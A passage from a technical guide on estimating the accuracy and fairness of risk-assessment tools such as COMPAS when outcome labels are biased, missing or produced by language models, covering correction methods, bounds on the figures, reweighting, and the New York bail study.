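| PPI++ | 0.020 |

Rogan–Gladen gains almost nothing here from the whole arrest file. Prediction-powered inference does the work of about 360 expert-checked cases.

The method also works when label errors depend on the flag. In the supervision example, 45% of flagged people have an arrest and investigators would find that about 50% offended, so the method adds 5 percentage points. Among unflagged people, it raises the rate from 2.4% to 5.9%. The estimated sensitivity is 0.80, and the evaluator does not need to know that the police catch 90% of flagged offenders and 40% of unflagged ones. With 40 flagged and 160 unflagged people in the sample, the standard error of sensitivity falls from 0.057 to 0.041.

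The advantage depends on drawing the expert-checked cases from the population under study. Lee and colleagues stress that Rogan–Gladen remains correct when the validation cases come from somewhere with a different event rate, provided the error rates are the same. Suppose the expert-checked cases came from a county where 40% of defendants offend and 33% are arrested. Adding the difference of 0.07 to the local arrest rate of 0.19 gives 0.26 instead of the correct 0.20. The Rogan–Gladen estimate, with a and b from that county, is still 0.20. The choice therefore depends on whether the evaluator has better reason to trust the sampling or the constancy of the error rates. The prediction-powered methods are preferable for someone who can draw a fresh local sample.

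### Labels from language models

Language models can now cheaply label thousands of case notes, medical reports and complaints, so experts may check only a tiny share of a dataset. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the errors in these labels are large enough to reverse conclusions, and that some popular remedies fail.

Repeated answers from the same model can be treated as separate measurements, but they may add little information because a model that misreads an item usually misreads it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgements from seven models, ten for each item, on whether an answer matched a reference answer, and used human labels as the truth. On the balanced half of their benchmark, ten answers from one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

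They then fitted a standard latent class model, which treats the ten answers as independent, in 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the false record rate missed the true value in all 42. It also understated a + b every time, typically by 0.31, because it treated consistent answers as accurate. A version with a parameter for the correlation between answers did far better on the balanced data, where its intervals covered the true false record rate in 90% of settings, but those intervals were about twelve times as wide.

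Expert labels on 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated event rate from 0.122 to 0.027 in the settings where the model was better than chance. The researchers chose those items so that events and non-events appeared in the right proportions, so a plain random sample would help less. The expert labels did not make the model better at sorting the remaining items, so an evaluator can use such a sample to correct a tool's overall figures but not its individual labels.

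Taking a majority vote across different models is better, but it does not remove the bias. Egami and Shin simulated a study comparing the tone of political advertisements on Facebook and television, with a true coefficient of 1.314. With a majority vote of three labellers, the estimate was off by 0.186 on average, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in under 2% of runs. With fifteen labellers, the bias was still 0.085. These are best-case results for majority voting, because the simulation made the labellers' errors independent. Egami and Shin's own method had a bias of 0.002 with the same three labellers.

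Another test of the new method used 1,412 real complaints to Chinese officials, labeled by three language models. Expert labels for every complaint gave a benchmark coefficient of −1.039. Each model's uncorrected labels gave coefficients between −1.869 and −0.388. The new method gave −0.844 with no expert labels, and a correction with 500 expert labels gave −1.279. Over repeated resampling, the new method's intervals contained the benchmark 86% of the time, short of the intended 95%, while intervals from the correction with expert labels did so 98% of the time. The shortfall would be expected if the three models share some errors.

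Reusing one set of error rates can be worse than making no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions, where the first was truly better by 0.048. A third model marked the answers and was much worse at marking the first model's (1 − a − b = 0.09) than the second's (1 − a − b = 0.38).

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
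|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate expert samples | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it more than doubled an error that was already in the wrong direction, and its interval excluded the truth by a wide margin. Using separate rates removed this false precision but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size threefold. Two groups in a fairness audit are like the two models here, so an auditor who uses one group's error rates for the other runs the same risk.

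Fiedler recommends estimating 1 − a − b, with an interval, separately for each side of a comparison before correcting any figures. A value near zero, or a clear difference between the two values, is a reason to weaken the claim. But on mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, and the shared-rate correction still reported a gap of −0.089 when the true gap was +0.003. Passing the check therefore does not justify using the same rates for both sides. Separate expert samples are safer. An evaluator with neither these nor another credible estimate of a and b can only put bounds on the tool's figures.

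## Bounding the figures when the label's error rates are unknown

An evaluator who cannot estimate a label's error rates can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values of a figure that the data and the stated assumptions allow. For arrest labels, the main assumption concerns the hidden share h, the proportion of all people who offended but have no arrest on record. A plausible range for h has to come from evidence on how often offending leads to arrest, which depends heavily on the offence and the place.

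### Where arrests track offending

Every year the US government surveys a large national sample of households about crimes they have suffered, including those they did not report to the police. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared the victims' descriptions of offenders with arrest records. Victims described 36% of the offenders in rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults as Black, and 36% of the people police arrested for these crimes were Black. White people made up 44% of the offenders victims described and 39% of those arrested, a difference within sampling error. Researchers have used such figures to argue for testing risk tools only on violent arrests.

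Matching shares suggest that the police miss Black and white offenders at similar average rates, but they do not measure how many offenders the police miss. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records in Presence of Unreported Crimes*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) used the survey to estimate how likely victims are to report each kind of crime, then weighted the police records accordingly. If half of all robberies of a certain kind reach the police, each recorded one counts as two. They estimate that about half of violent crimes reach the police and one in five leads to an arrest.

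| Offence | Arrests per 100 known to police (white / Black offenders) | Arrests per 100 committed (white / Black offenders) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 24 / 22 | 5 / 5 |
| Robbery | 33 / 17 | 17 / 9 |
| Aggravated assault | 56 / 40 | 34 / 25 |
| Simple assault | 50 / 38 | 22 / 18 |

The figures for all sex offences are very rough, with standard errors of about 20 points. Where arrest rates differed by race, the police arrested white offenders more often. Most of that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the circumstances of the crime, except in robbery, where white offenders had 23% higher odds of arrest.

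Location explains much of the raw gap in arrest rates between white and Black offenders. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) studied violent crimes with one victim and one offender in 16 states. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. But in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, 26% of assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each area, the arrest rates for the two races were similar.

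A tool trained on arrests from both cities would therefore underestimate offending in Memphis, and adding the city as an input could increase the error, as the neighbourhood input did in the earlier arrest simulation. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) suggest that arrest rates may be low in places with many Black offenders because police put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police cooperate less, but these explanations cannot be distinguished using the records.

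### Where arrests and offending diverge

Drug crimes usually have no victim to report them, so arrests depend on where the police look. Rothwell (2014), in Brookings' *How the War on Drugs Damages Black Social Mobility*, reports that police arrested Black people at 3.6 times the white rate for selling drugs and 2.5 times for possession. Yet in surveys, about equal shares of both groups said they had used drugs in the past month, and among people aged 12 to 25, 6.6% of white respondents and 5.0% of Black respondents said they had sold drugs.

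The gap also grows with age. In a national survey of 8,984 young people, Black respondents had 83% higher odds of a drug arrest than white respondents by age 22, and 235% higher odds at age 27, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of a study by the criminologist Ojmarrh Mitchell and co-authors.

Self-reports also contain errors. *Racial Disparity in U.S. Drug Arrests* (1995) attributed 10 points of a 23-point disparity to race-neutral factors and could not explain the other 13. It recommended checking whether people active in crime deny their drug use more often. Such denial could account for part of the gap, so survey figures should inform a range for h rather than a single value.

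Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that many risk tools still count arrests for any new crime, including drug crimes. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much this matters for four tools in use, including the PSA bail tool's scores for new arrest and new violent arrest.

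The researchers sampled 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, and compared Black and white people of similar age, sex and arrest record. Black people scored higher by 0.5 to 2.8% of each tool's range. The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how often each group's offences lead to arrest, added simulated unrecorded offences to people's histories, and matched them again on the combined record. The gaps grew to between 4.5 and 11%, with the gap in the PSA's new-arrest score rising from 1.1 to 7.1%.

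The simulation applies national arrest rates to one county and relies on two settings that no available data can determine. The Black–white gap persisted across the settings tested, but the Hispanic–white gap was unstable. The study compares scores among people with similar histories, so it does not measure how well the tools predict future crime.

### From a hidden share to bounds

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive bounds that need only a value for h, which they call α. They assume that label error is one-sided, meaning the police miss some offenders but arrest only people who have offended. They make no assumption about which of the people who were not arrested are offenders.

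The method can be applied to the 1,000 defendants whose offences the police miss at random 30% of the time. The tool flags 320 people, of whom 112 have an arrest and 208 do not. Of the 680 unflagged people, 28 have an arrest and 652 do not. Suppose the evaluator knows only these counts and believes that h is 0.06, so 60 of the 860 people without an arrest offended. Let k be the number of those 60 whom the tool flagged. Then there are 200 offenders and 800 others, and

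false positive rate = (208 − k) / 800

false negative rate = (88 − k) / 200

precision = (112 + k) / 320

The false negative rate is one minus sensitivity. Its numerator is the 28 unflagged people with an arrest plus the 60 − k unflagged hidden offenders. The evaluator does not know k, which can be anything from 0 to 60.

| Hidden offenders whom the tool flagged (k) | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
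|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 48 (the truth) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.185 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The first and last rows give the bounds. The arrest records alone give 0.24, 0.20 and 0.35.

The general formulas use shares of the whole group. F₁ is the share who are flagged by the tool and have an arrest, and F₀ is the share who are flagged and have no arrest. U₁ is the share who have an arrest but are not flagged. P is the share with an arrest, and N is the share without one.

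| Figure | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | (F₀ − h) / (N − h) | F₀ / (N − h) |
| False negative rate | U₁ / (P + h) | (U₁ + h) / (P + h) |
| Precision | F₁ / (F₁ + F₀) | (F₁ + h) / (F₁ + F₀) |

The formulas hold as long as h is no larger than either F₀ or the share of unflagged people without an arrest. If h exceeds one of these, the corresponding cell is too small to contain all the hidden offenders.

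All three figures improve as k rises, so the best false positive rate cannot occur together with the worst false negative rate. An evaluator who reports the intervals separately should say so. If the police arrest no innocent people, true precision is at least as high as measured precision for any value of h. A court that needs to know only whether at least a third of flagged defendants offend can therefore answer yes here, apart from sampling error, without estimating h.

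AUC also has bounds: it is lowest if the hidden offenders are the lowest-scoring people without an arrest, and highest if they are the highest-scoring ones. If the tool gives only two scores, AUC here can range from 0.65 to 0.84. The measured AUC is 0.78 and the true AUC is 0.80.

### The COMPAS re-analysis

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores that COMPAS gave to defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new offence on record within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among defendants with a new offence on record in that period, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as lower risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

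Critics, including the tool's developer, replied that unequal error rates do not show bias. They argued that a fair score should mean the same thing for both races, and COMPAS roughly met that standard, with a precision of 0.63 for Black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants. Several researchers then proved that when the recorded reoffending rates of two groups differ, an imperfect tool cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates. Many readers concluded that the unequal error rates merely reflected different reoffending rates and would disappear if the two groups offended equally.

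Fogliato and colleagues (2020) tested that conclusion. The recorded reoffending rate was 12 percentage points lower for white defendants, so they set h to 0.12 for white defendants and assumed the records for Black defendants were complete. Under these assumptions, both groups reoffend at the same rate. Applying the bounds to ProPublica's published counts gives these ranges.

| | Black defendants, measured | White defendants, measured | White defendants if h = 0.12 |
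|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.29 |
| False negative rate | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.37 to 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 to 0.94 |

Even if the groups reoffend at the same rate, neither error rate can be equal across them, however the hidden offenders are divided between flagged and unflagged people. Precision can be equal, but only if the tool flagged about a tenth of the hidden offenders.

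The effect of hidden white offenders on the error-rate gaps ProPublica measured depends on the share of them whom COMPAS rated as higher risk. If that share is above 23%, the measured false positive rate for white defendants, the true rate is lower, because taking the hidden offenders out of the non-offender group removes a disproportionate number of flagged people. The gap in false positive rates with Black defendants then widens. If the share is below 52%, the share of recorded white offenders whom COMPAS flagged, the true false negative rate for white defendants is higher than the measured one, and the gap in false negative rates widens. Between 23% and 52%, both gaps widen, and no share narrows both.

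The range from 23% to 52% is also the most plausible. A share below 23% would mean that the tool rates hidden offenders as safer than white defendants with no arrest as a whole, most of whom presumably did not offend. A share above 52% would mean that the tool identifies uncaught offenders better than caught ones. Fogliato and colleagues consider this unlikely, although it could happen if people with long records had learned to avoid arrest.

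Assuming complete records for Black defendants merely simplifies the calculation, since the bounds apply to each group separately. But if both groups have hidden offenders, the size of the gap depends on four unknowns, the numbers of flagged and unflagged hidden offenders in each group. A critic could also cite the evidence on violent crime to argue that the extra hidden offenders are among Black defendants. If 5% of Black defendants were hidden offenders and the white records were complete, the Black false positive rate would be between 0.39 and 0.50 and the false negative rate between 0.26 and 0.34, so both gaps would keep their direction.

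### Arguing for a value of h

The bounds replace the unknown error rates with another unknown, h, so a critic can object that they only move the problem. The evaluator still has to justify a range for h, and survey evidence is easy to misuse here because surveys give the chance of an arrest per crime, while the label records whether a person was arrested at all during the follow-up period.

Suppose each crime has a 20% chance of leading to an arrest, independently of the others, and 140 of 1,000 defendants are arrested. If every offender committed one crime, there would be 700 offenders and h would be 0.56. If every offender committed five, the police would arrest 67% of offenders at least once, so there would be about 208 offenders and h would be 0.07. With ten crimes each, h would be 0.02. An evaluator therefore needs evidence on how often people offend as well as on the chance of arrest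 per crime. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) point to surveys of prisoners and long-term studies, which find that most offenders commit a few crimes a year and a small group commits more than 100. Many of these studies cover young people in a few places, so the results may not apply to an adult court elsewhere.

Estimating h from the label itself gives unstable results. In the 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues tried two standard methods on the COMPAS data. Using the anchor method, which assumes that some defendants are certain to reoffend, they estimated that the police miss 12 to 18% of white reoffenders, depending on the learning algorithm. The other method, which makes the stronger assumption that a person's recorded facts determine whether they will reoffend, gave 54 to 55%. These estimates correspond to an h of about 0.05 to 0.09 and nearly 0.5, respectively. Fogliato and colleagues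 doubt that the assumptions hold.

### Narrowing the bounds

Critics can also object that the bounds are too wide to be useful. The measured AUC of COMPAS was about 0.69 for both races. With h at 0.05, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. With h at 0.12, it could be anywhere from 0.51, little better than guessing, to 0.84. An evaluator can narrow these ranges with better evidence on h or assumptions about who the hidden offenders are.

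Guessing h too low makes the results look more certain than they are. In the 1,000-person example, lowering the guess from 0.06 to 0.02 narrows the range for the false negative rate from 0.14–0.44 to 0.18–0.30, and the range for precision from 0.35–0.54 to 0.35–0.41. But the narrower range for precision excludes the true value of 0.50, because the true h is 0.06.

Alternatively, the evaluator can keep h at 0.06 and assume that the tool flags hidden offenders at a rate between its rates for people without an arrest (24%) and for arrested offenders (80%). Then k lies between about 15 and 48, the false positive rate between 0.20 and 0.24, the false negative rate between 0.20 and 0.37, and precision between 0.40 and 0.50. The true value is at one end of each range, so even this moderate assumption leaves no margin for error in that direction.

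The strongest common assumption is that the police are equally likely to miss any offender. This fixes k at 48 and turns each range into a single number, as in the correction for random misses. The assumption is hard to defend for arrests, given the differences between Memphis and Nashville.

To see how likely the extremes are, Fogliato and colleagues simulated cases in which the chance of being caught rises or falls steadily with risk. In these simulations, the tool never flagged all of the hidden offenders, so the bounds are probably too cautious in most real cases. They also constructed an example that reaches an extreme, so an extreme cannot be ruled out from the data alone.

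### Reporting where a finding reverses

An evaluator who cannot defend a single value of h can report the smallest value that could overturn each finding, so that readers can judge whether that much error is plausible. In the earlier fairness audit of two groups of 1,000 people, measured precision was 0.50 in group A and 0.35 in group B. If group A's records are complete, the gap disappears when 48 of the 208 people in group B whom the tool flagged but the police did not arrest are hidden offenders. The finding can therefore reverse once h passes 0.048. That is the smallest possible value, because it assumes the tool flagged every hidden offender. If hidden offenders were a random sample of people without an arrest, h would have to reach about 0.20 to close the gap.

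Some of the COMPAS findings remain true with much more label error than others. The first three rows below apply the same arithmetic to ProPublica's counts, and the others come from Fogliato and colleagues (2020). All rows assume complete records for Black defendants.

| Finding about COMPAS | Hidden share of white defendants that could overturn it |
|---|---|
| White defendants have a lower false positive rate | 0.29, if the tool flagged none of the hidden offenders |
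| White defendants have a higher false negative rate | None: the rate cannot fall below 0.35 |
| White defendants have slightly lower precision | 0.013, if the tool flagged all of the hidden offenders |
| Calibrated by race, in a regression test | 0.04 for some placements, 0.07 for all |
| Calibrated by race, in a test of each score level | About 0.01 (20 to 30 people) |

Only 349 white defendants had a higher-risk rating and no new offence on record, which limits how far undetected offending could lower the false negative rate for white defendants. Even if all 349 had reoffended undetected, the tool would still have missed 35% of white offenders, compared with 28% of Black offenders.

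The regression test checks whether race still predicts arrest among people with the same score. The other test compares arrest rates by race at each of the ten COMPAS score levels. Twenty hidden offenders are enough to make the tool fail this second test if all of them are at level 8, where the gap between the races was already largest. When the researchers limited how many hidden offenders could be at any one level, the number needed rose to 30. A tool can fail a significance test without having a large error, but ProPublica's critics had relied on COMPAS passing such tests.

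A reversal point can also be a reason not to correct a tool. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk model from Pennsylvania sentencing data that overestimated the re-arrest risk of white offenders. The usual correction would lower their scores, which would widen the difference in how courts treat white and Black offenders. But a hidden share of 0.03 among white offenders could account for the whole overestimate, and would mean that the police had missed only 6.9% of white reoffenders. If the hidden share were above 0.13, the model might be underestimating their risk. A sentencing commission that lowered the scores would be assuming that the police detect white and Black reoffenders almost equally well.

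### Extending the method to other faults

The formulas of 2020 cover one kind of error and a few measures, and a new problem would normally need new algebra. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automate this algebra in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The analyst draws a causal diagram of how the recorded data differ from the data they want, sets a numerical limit on the size of that difference, and adds any further assumptions. Software then searches for the lowest and highest values a fairness measure could take given the data and assumptions. It needs only each person's group, label and decision from the tool, not the tool's inputs.

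Fawkes and colleagues checked the method against the COMPAS bounds and got the same results. They then assumed the opposite error, in which the police wrongly arrest some people but miss no offenders, and some results changed direction. If 20 of the 140 arrests in the 1,000-person example were mistaken and the police missed nobody, true precision would be between 0.29 and 0.35, so the measured 0.35 would be an upper bound instead of a lower bound. An evaluator who cannot rule out wrongful arrests should run the method under both assumptions.

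A third run used the assumption that errors depend only on the true outcome and the person's group. This reduced the false negative rate to a single number and sharply narrowed the other ranges. Fawkes and colleagues warn that such narrowing can create a false sense of security when the assumptions are unrealistic. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time, to see which one produces the result.

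The method also covers outcomes that are missing for some people, such as detained defendants, and policies that change the outcome, such as the interest rate on a loan. Fawkes and colleagues reviewed the standard datasets in fairness research that involve a real decision. All of them had at least one of the three faults, and about 60% had all three.

Label errors and missing data can also compound. One analysis of a model trained to equalise error rates on a dataset of adult incomes allowed up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. Under those assumptions, the gap in error rates between groups could be as large as the measure allows, so the original test result put no upper limit on it.

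Across 14 datasets, measures that rely more heavily on the label were more fragile. Demographic parity was the most robust because it compares the share of each group that the tool flags and does not use the label. Comparisons of error rates were more fragile, and comparisons of precision were the most fragile, so an evaluator who needs to compare precision between groups will probably need the best evidence on label error. Demographic parity's robustness does not make it the right standard, since it cannot show whether the tool flags the right people.

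## Evaluating a tool when outcomes exist only for some people

The hidden offenders in the previous section were labeled incorrectly, whereas with selective labels some people have no label at all. Nobody can find out whether a detained defendant would have come to court or whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Hospitals also have missing labels, because they learn whether a patient has a disease only if a doctor orders the test, but a later test can still supply the label.

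The tool will score everyone who comes to court, applies for a loan or sees the doctor, so an evaluation has to cover the people without outcomes too.

### Why the labelled cases mislead

A model trained on released defendants is trained only on people whom a judge considered safe enough to release. It estimates the risk among people with facts X for whom the human decision produced an outcome, written P(Y | X, D = 1) in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018). The court needs the risk among everyone with those facts, P(Y | X).

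Suppose a bank's officers lend to applicants without a regular salary only when they know the family business. Few of these borrowers default, so a model trained on the bank's loans learns that a missing salary doesn't raise the risk of default. A test on held-out loans from the same bank will show the same pattern, because the same officers chose those borrowers. The model goes wrong only when it scores applicants whom no officer knows. Retraining on the newly accepted borrowers may not fix the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a decision-maker who retrains this way ends up arbitrarily far from the right model.

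A tool's accuracy on labelled cases also doesn't show whether it would improve on the decisions people now make. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and three co-authors trained an algorithm on New York bail cases, and it reached an AUC of 0.707 among released defendants. Even a tool with a far higher AUC could not improve judges' decisions if they already separated risky defendants from safe ones perfectly, whereas a much weaker tool could if they released people at random.

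### Reweighting the labelled cases

If an evaluator knows how likely each kind of person was to be released, the released people can stand in for similar people whom judges detained. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, judges released all 680 people the tool would not flag and a random half of the 320 it would flag, so each released person in the flagged group represents two people.

| | Released | Weight | Estimated total |
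|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, event | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Flagged, no event | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Not flagged, event | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Not flagged, no event | 640 | 1 | 640 |

The last column matches the true table. Sensitivity rises from 0.67 among the released to 0.80, and the false positive rate rises from 0.11 to 0.20.

The general formula uses π(X), the chance that someone with recorded facts X was released. Let D be 1 for a released person and 0 for a detained one, and let L be the tool's loss on that person, for instance 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. Over all n people, the estimated average loss is

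(1/n) × Σ D × L / π(X)

Detained people contribute zero to the sum, so released people like them get more weight. The tool misclassifies 120 of the 840 released defendants, an unweighted error rate of 0.14. Giving 80 of those errors a weight of 2 makes the sum 80 × 2 + 40 = 200, which yields the correct error rate of 0.20 for all 1,000 defendants.

The evaluator can also predict losses instead of weighting them. This involves fitting an outcome model, μ(X), which gives the average loss among released people with facts X, and then averaging its predictions over everyone. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) takes a similar approach to lending. It regresses funded applicants' outcomes on their recorded facts and uses the estimated risk as the outcome for every applicant, including those whose real outcome is on file.

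Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods:

(1/n) × Σ [ μ(X) + D × (L − μ(X)) / π(X) ]

The first term is the outcome model's prediction for everyone. The second takes the prediction errors for people with outcomes and weights them to represent the whole population. These corrections average out to zero if μ is right, whatever the weights are, and they remove any error in μ if π is right.

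Suppose a crude outcome model estimates the tool's error rate among flagged people at 0.30 when the true rate is 0.50, or the evaluator believes that judges released 80% of flagged people when they released 50%. The table gives the estimated error rate under each mistake.

| | Both right | Outcome model wrong | Release chances wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
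| Outcome model only | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Doubly robust | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The combined method works if either the release chances or the outcome model is correct, but it can fail if both are wrong. Evaluators rarely get either exactly right, so the practical benefit is that small errors in both do less damage than the same errors would in either method alone.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the method to places where the tool has never run. They multiply each person's weight by a second factor, the frequency of that kind of person in the new place divided by their frequency in the old one. Suppose that in a second county the tool would flag 500 people in 1,000 instead of 320, and that people with the same facts have the same risk in both counties. Each released flagged person then counts for 2 × 500/320 = 3.125 people, each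 unflagged person counts for 500/680 = 0.74, and the expected error rate is 0.28. In experiments on eICU, a database of electronic health records, their estimates were closer to the tool's true performance than those from methods that corrected only for missing outcomes or only for the change of population.

### The two conditions for reweighting

Reweighting requires that past decisions depended only on recorded facts, so that judges in effect released at random among people with the same X. Statisticians call this condition selection on observables, and the earlier example of confounding violates it. The judges in that example also release half of the 320 flagged defendants, but they choose whom to release using what they hear in court, and only 40 of the 160 released go on to offend. The evaluator again counts each released defendant twice.

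| | Released cases only | Reweighted | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Reweighting improves the estimate of sensitivity, does not improve the estimate of precision, and overcorrects the estimate of the false positive rate. Ulichney and Coston point out that the condition cannot be tested directly with the data, so an evaluator has to argue for it from knowledge of how the decisions were made. An automated lending rule that used only the application form satisfies the condition by construction, but the decisions of a judge who questions the defendant probably do not.

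The other condition, positivity, is that every kind of person sometimes received the decision that yields an outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it rarely holds where people make the decisions, because the cases experts find easiest never enter the labelled data. In New Hampshire, for instance, defendants may be ineligible for release if police arrested them for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order. Reweighting the data cannot represent a group in which nobody has an outcome, and a model can score such people only by extrapolating from people unlike them.

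Very low chances of release also cause trouble. If judges released 2 of 100 defendants of some kind, each of the two counts for 50 people, so one missed hearing counts as 50. An evaluator can look for this problem by estimating every person's chance of release and listing those close to zero. One remedy is to leave these people out and say so. The figures then describe the tool's performance only on the kinds of people whom judges sometimes release.

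When the conditions fail, the data usually give a range instead of a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the trade-off between a tool's fairness and its accuracy, obtains single values only by assuming both conditions. The next section covers how to calculate such ranges when past decisions used hidden information.

### Contraction

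Judges differ in how often they release people, and an evaluator can use this difference to compare a tool with judges without assuming that the file records everything the judges knew. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposed this method, called contraction, and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate among judges who hear similar cases. Suppose this judge heard 100 defendants and released 90, of whom 12 failed to appear in court.
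2. Rank the 90 released defendants by the tool's risk score.
3. To test a release rate of 70%, drop the 20 whom the tool ranks riskiest, as if the court had detained them.
4. Count the failures among the other 70. If 7 of the 12 failures were among the 20, then 5 remain, and the failure rate is 5 in 100.
5. Compare this with judges who released about 70% of similar defendants.

The denominator is all 100 defendants, not just the 70 released, so that judges with different release rates can be compared. If the evaluator had dropped 20 people at random, about 9 failures to appear would have remained. If a stricter judge released 70 of 100 similar defendants and 8 failed to appear, that judge did a little better than random selection, and the tool did better than the judge.

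The method only simulates jailing people who were released. The effect of that change on missed hearings is known, because a person in jail cannot miss one by absconding, so evaluators don't need to guess what detained people would have done if released.

Contraction needs comparable caseloads. If the lenient judge sits in a court that handles shoplifting and the strict judge hears robberies, the difference between 5% and 8% may come from the cases. Random assignment of cases to judges solves this. Where assignment only seems haphazard, the evaluator should compare the age, charges and records of the defendants each judge saw. The method also needs a lenient judge who has heard many cases. With 100 defendants, the standard error of the 5% failure rate is about 2 percentage points, too large to distinguish 5% from 8% reliably. Evaluators can reduce it by pooling cases from several lenient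 judges.

The method cannot test a release rate higher than the most lenient judge's, which is 90% here. It also measures a joint policy, in which the lenient judge detains some people first and the tool then picks more, rather than the tool acting alone. The lenient judge detained 10 people, and the tool might have ranked 4 of them among the safest 70. Acting alone, it would have released those 4 and instead detained the 4 riskiest of the 70 people released in the test. If 1 of the 4 it would have detained failed to appear, the tool's own failure rate could be anywhere from 4 to 8 in 100, compared with 5 in 100 for the joint policy. This matters less the more often the judge's 10 detentions agree with the tool's ranking.

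### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and Lakkaraju's study applied these ideas to 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013 and received a release decision from a judge. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will not return to court, so the researchers trained their algorithm to predict missed court dates. They call a missed date a "crime" for convenience, and most of their headline crime figures refer to missed dates.

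The algorithm was a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It used the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. It gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of failing to appear. Judges released 48.5% of that group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. So at least among those released, the defendants it rated riskiest were in fact high-risk. The judges already had a six-item checklist from a local non-profit, so the algorithm was compared with judges who had some statistical help.

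#### The comparison with stricter judges

Within a given courthouse, month and day of the week, the judge assigned to a case depended on who was working, and the researchers found no sign that lenient and strict judges received different defendants. They sorted judges into fifths by release rate. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth had a release rate 6.6 percentage points lower and 9.9% fewer missed court dates.

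Stricter judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient judges. Starting from the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction in missed court dates by jailing only 2.8 points more. With the algorithm choosing whom to jail, a 6.6-point increase would have reduced missed dates by 20.1%. The stricter judges could have chosen all the extra defendants they jailed from the riskiest 12%, but chose only a third from that group. The rest were lower-risk, so a difference in risk tolerance alone does not explain why the judges' decisions differed from the algorithm's.

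#### Letting the algorithm rank everyone

The researchers then simulated a policy in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and the court releases those it ranks safest. This policy releases some people whom judges jailed, so contraction alone cannot evaluate it. The researchers gave each of these people the outcome rate of released defendants with similar recorded facts, which again assumes that judges' decisions depended only on recorded facts.

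In the final version, the simulated policy reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures are upper bounds because they assume that judges follow every recommendation. Finding out how often they would do so would require a trial.

#### Checks on hidden information

Judges may have jailed people for reasons not recorded in the file, and the released people used in their place may have been safer. The researchers tested for this in several ways.

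The researchers trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict outcomes among people released by stricter ones. If the lenient judges were especially good at spotting danger that the file does not show, the predictions would have been too low, but they closely matched the actual rates. The same judge also releases more people in some courthouses and months than in others, and after adjusting for predicted risk, the researchers found that the failure rate did not depend on this variation. Both checks are reassuring about people near the margin, whom some judges release and others jail, but they provide little evidence about the 17.1% whom even the most lenient judges detained.

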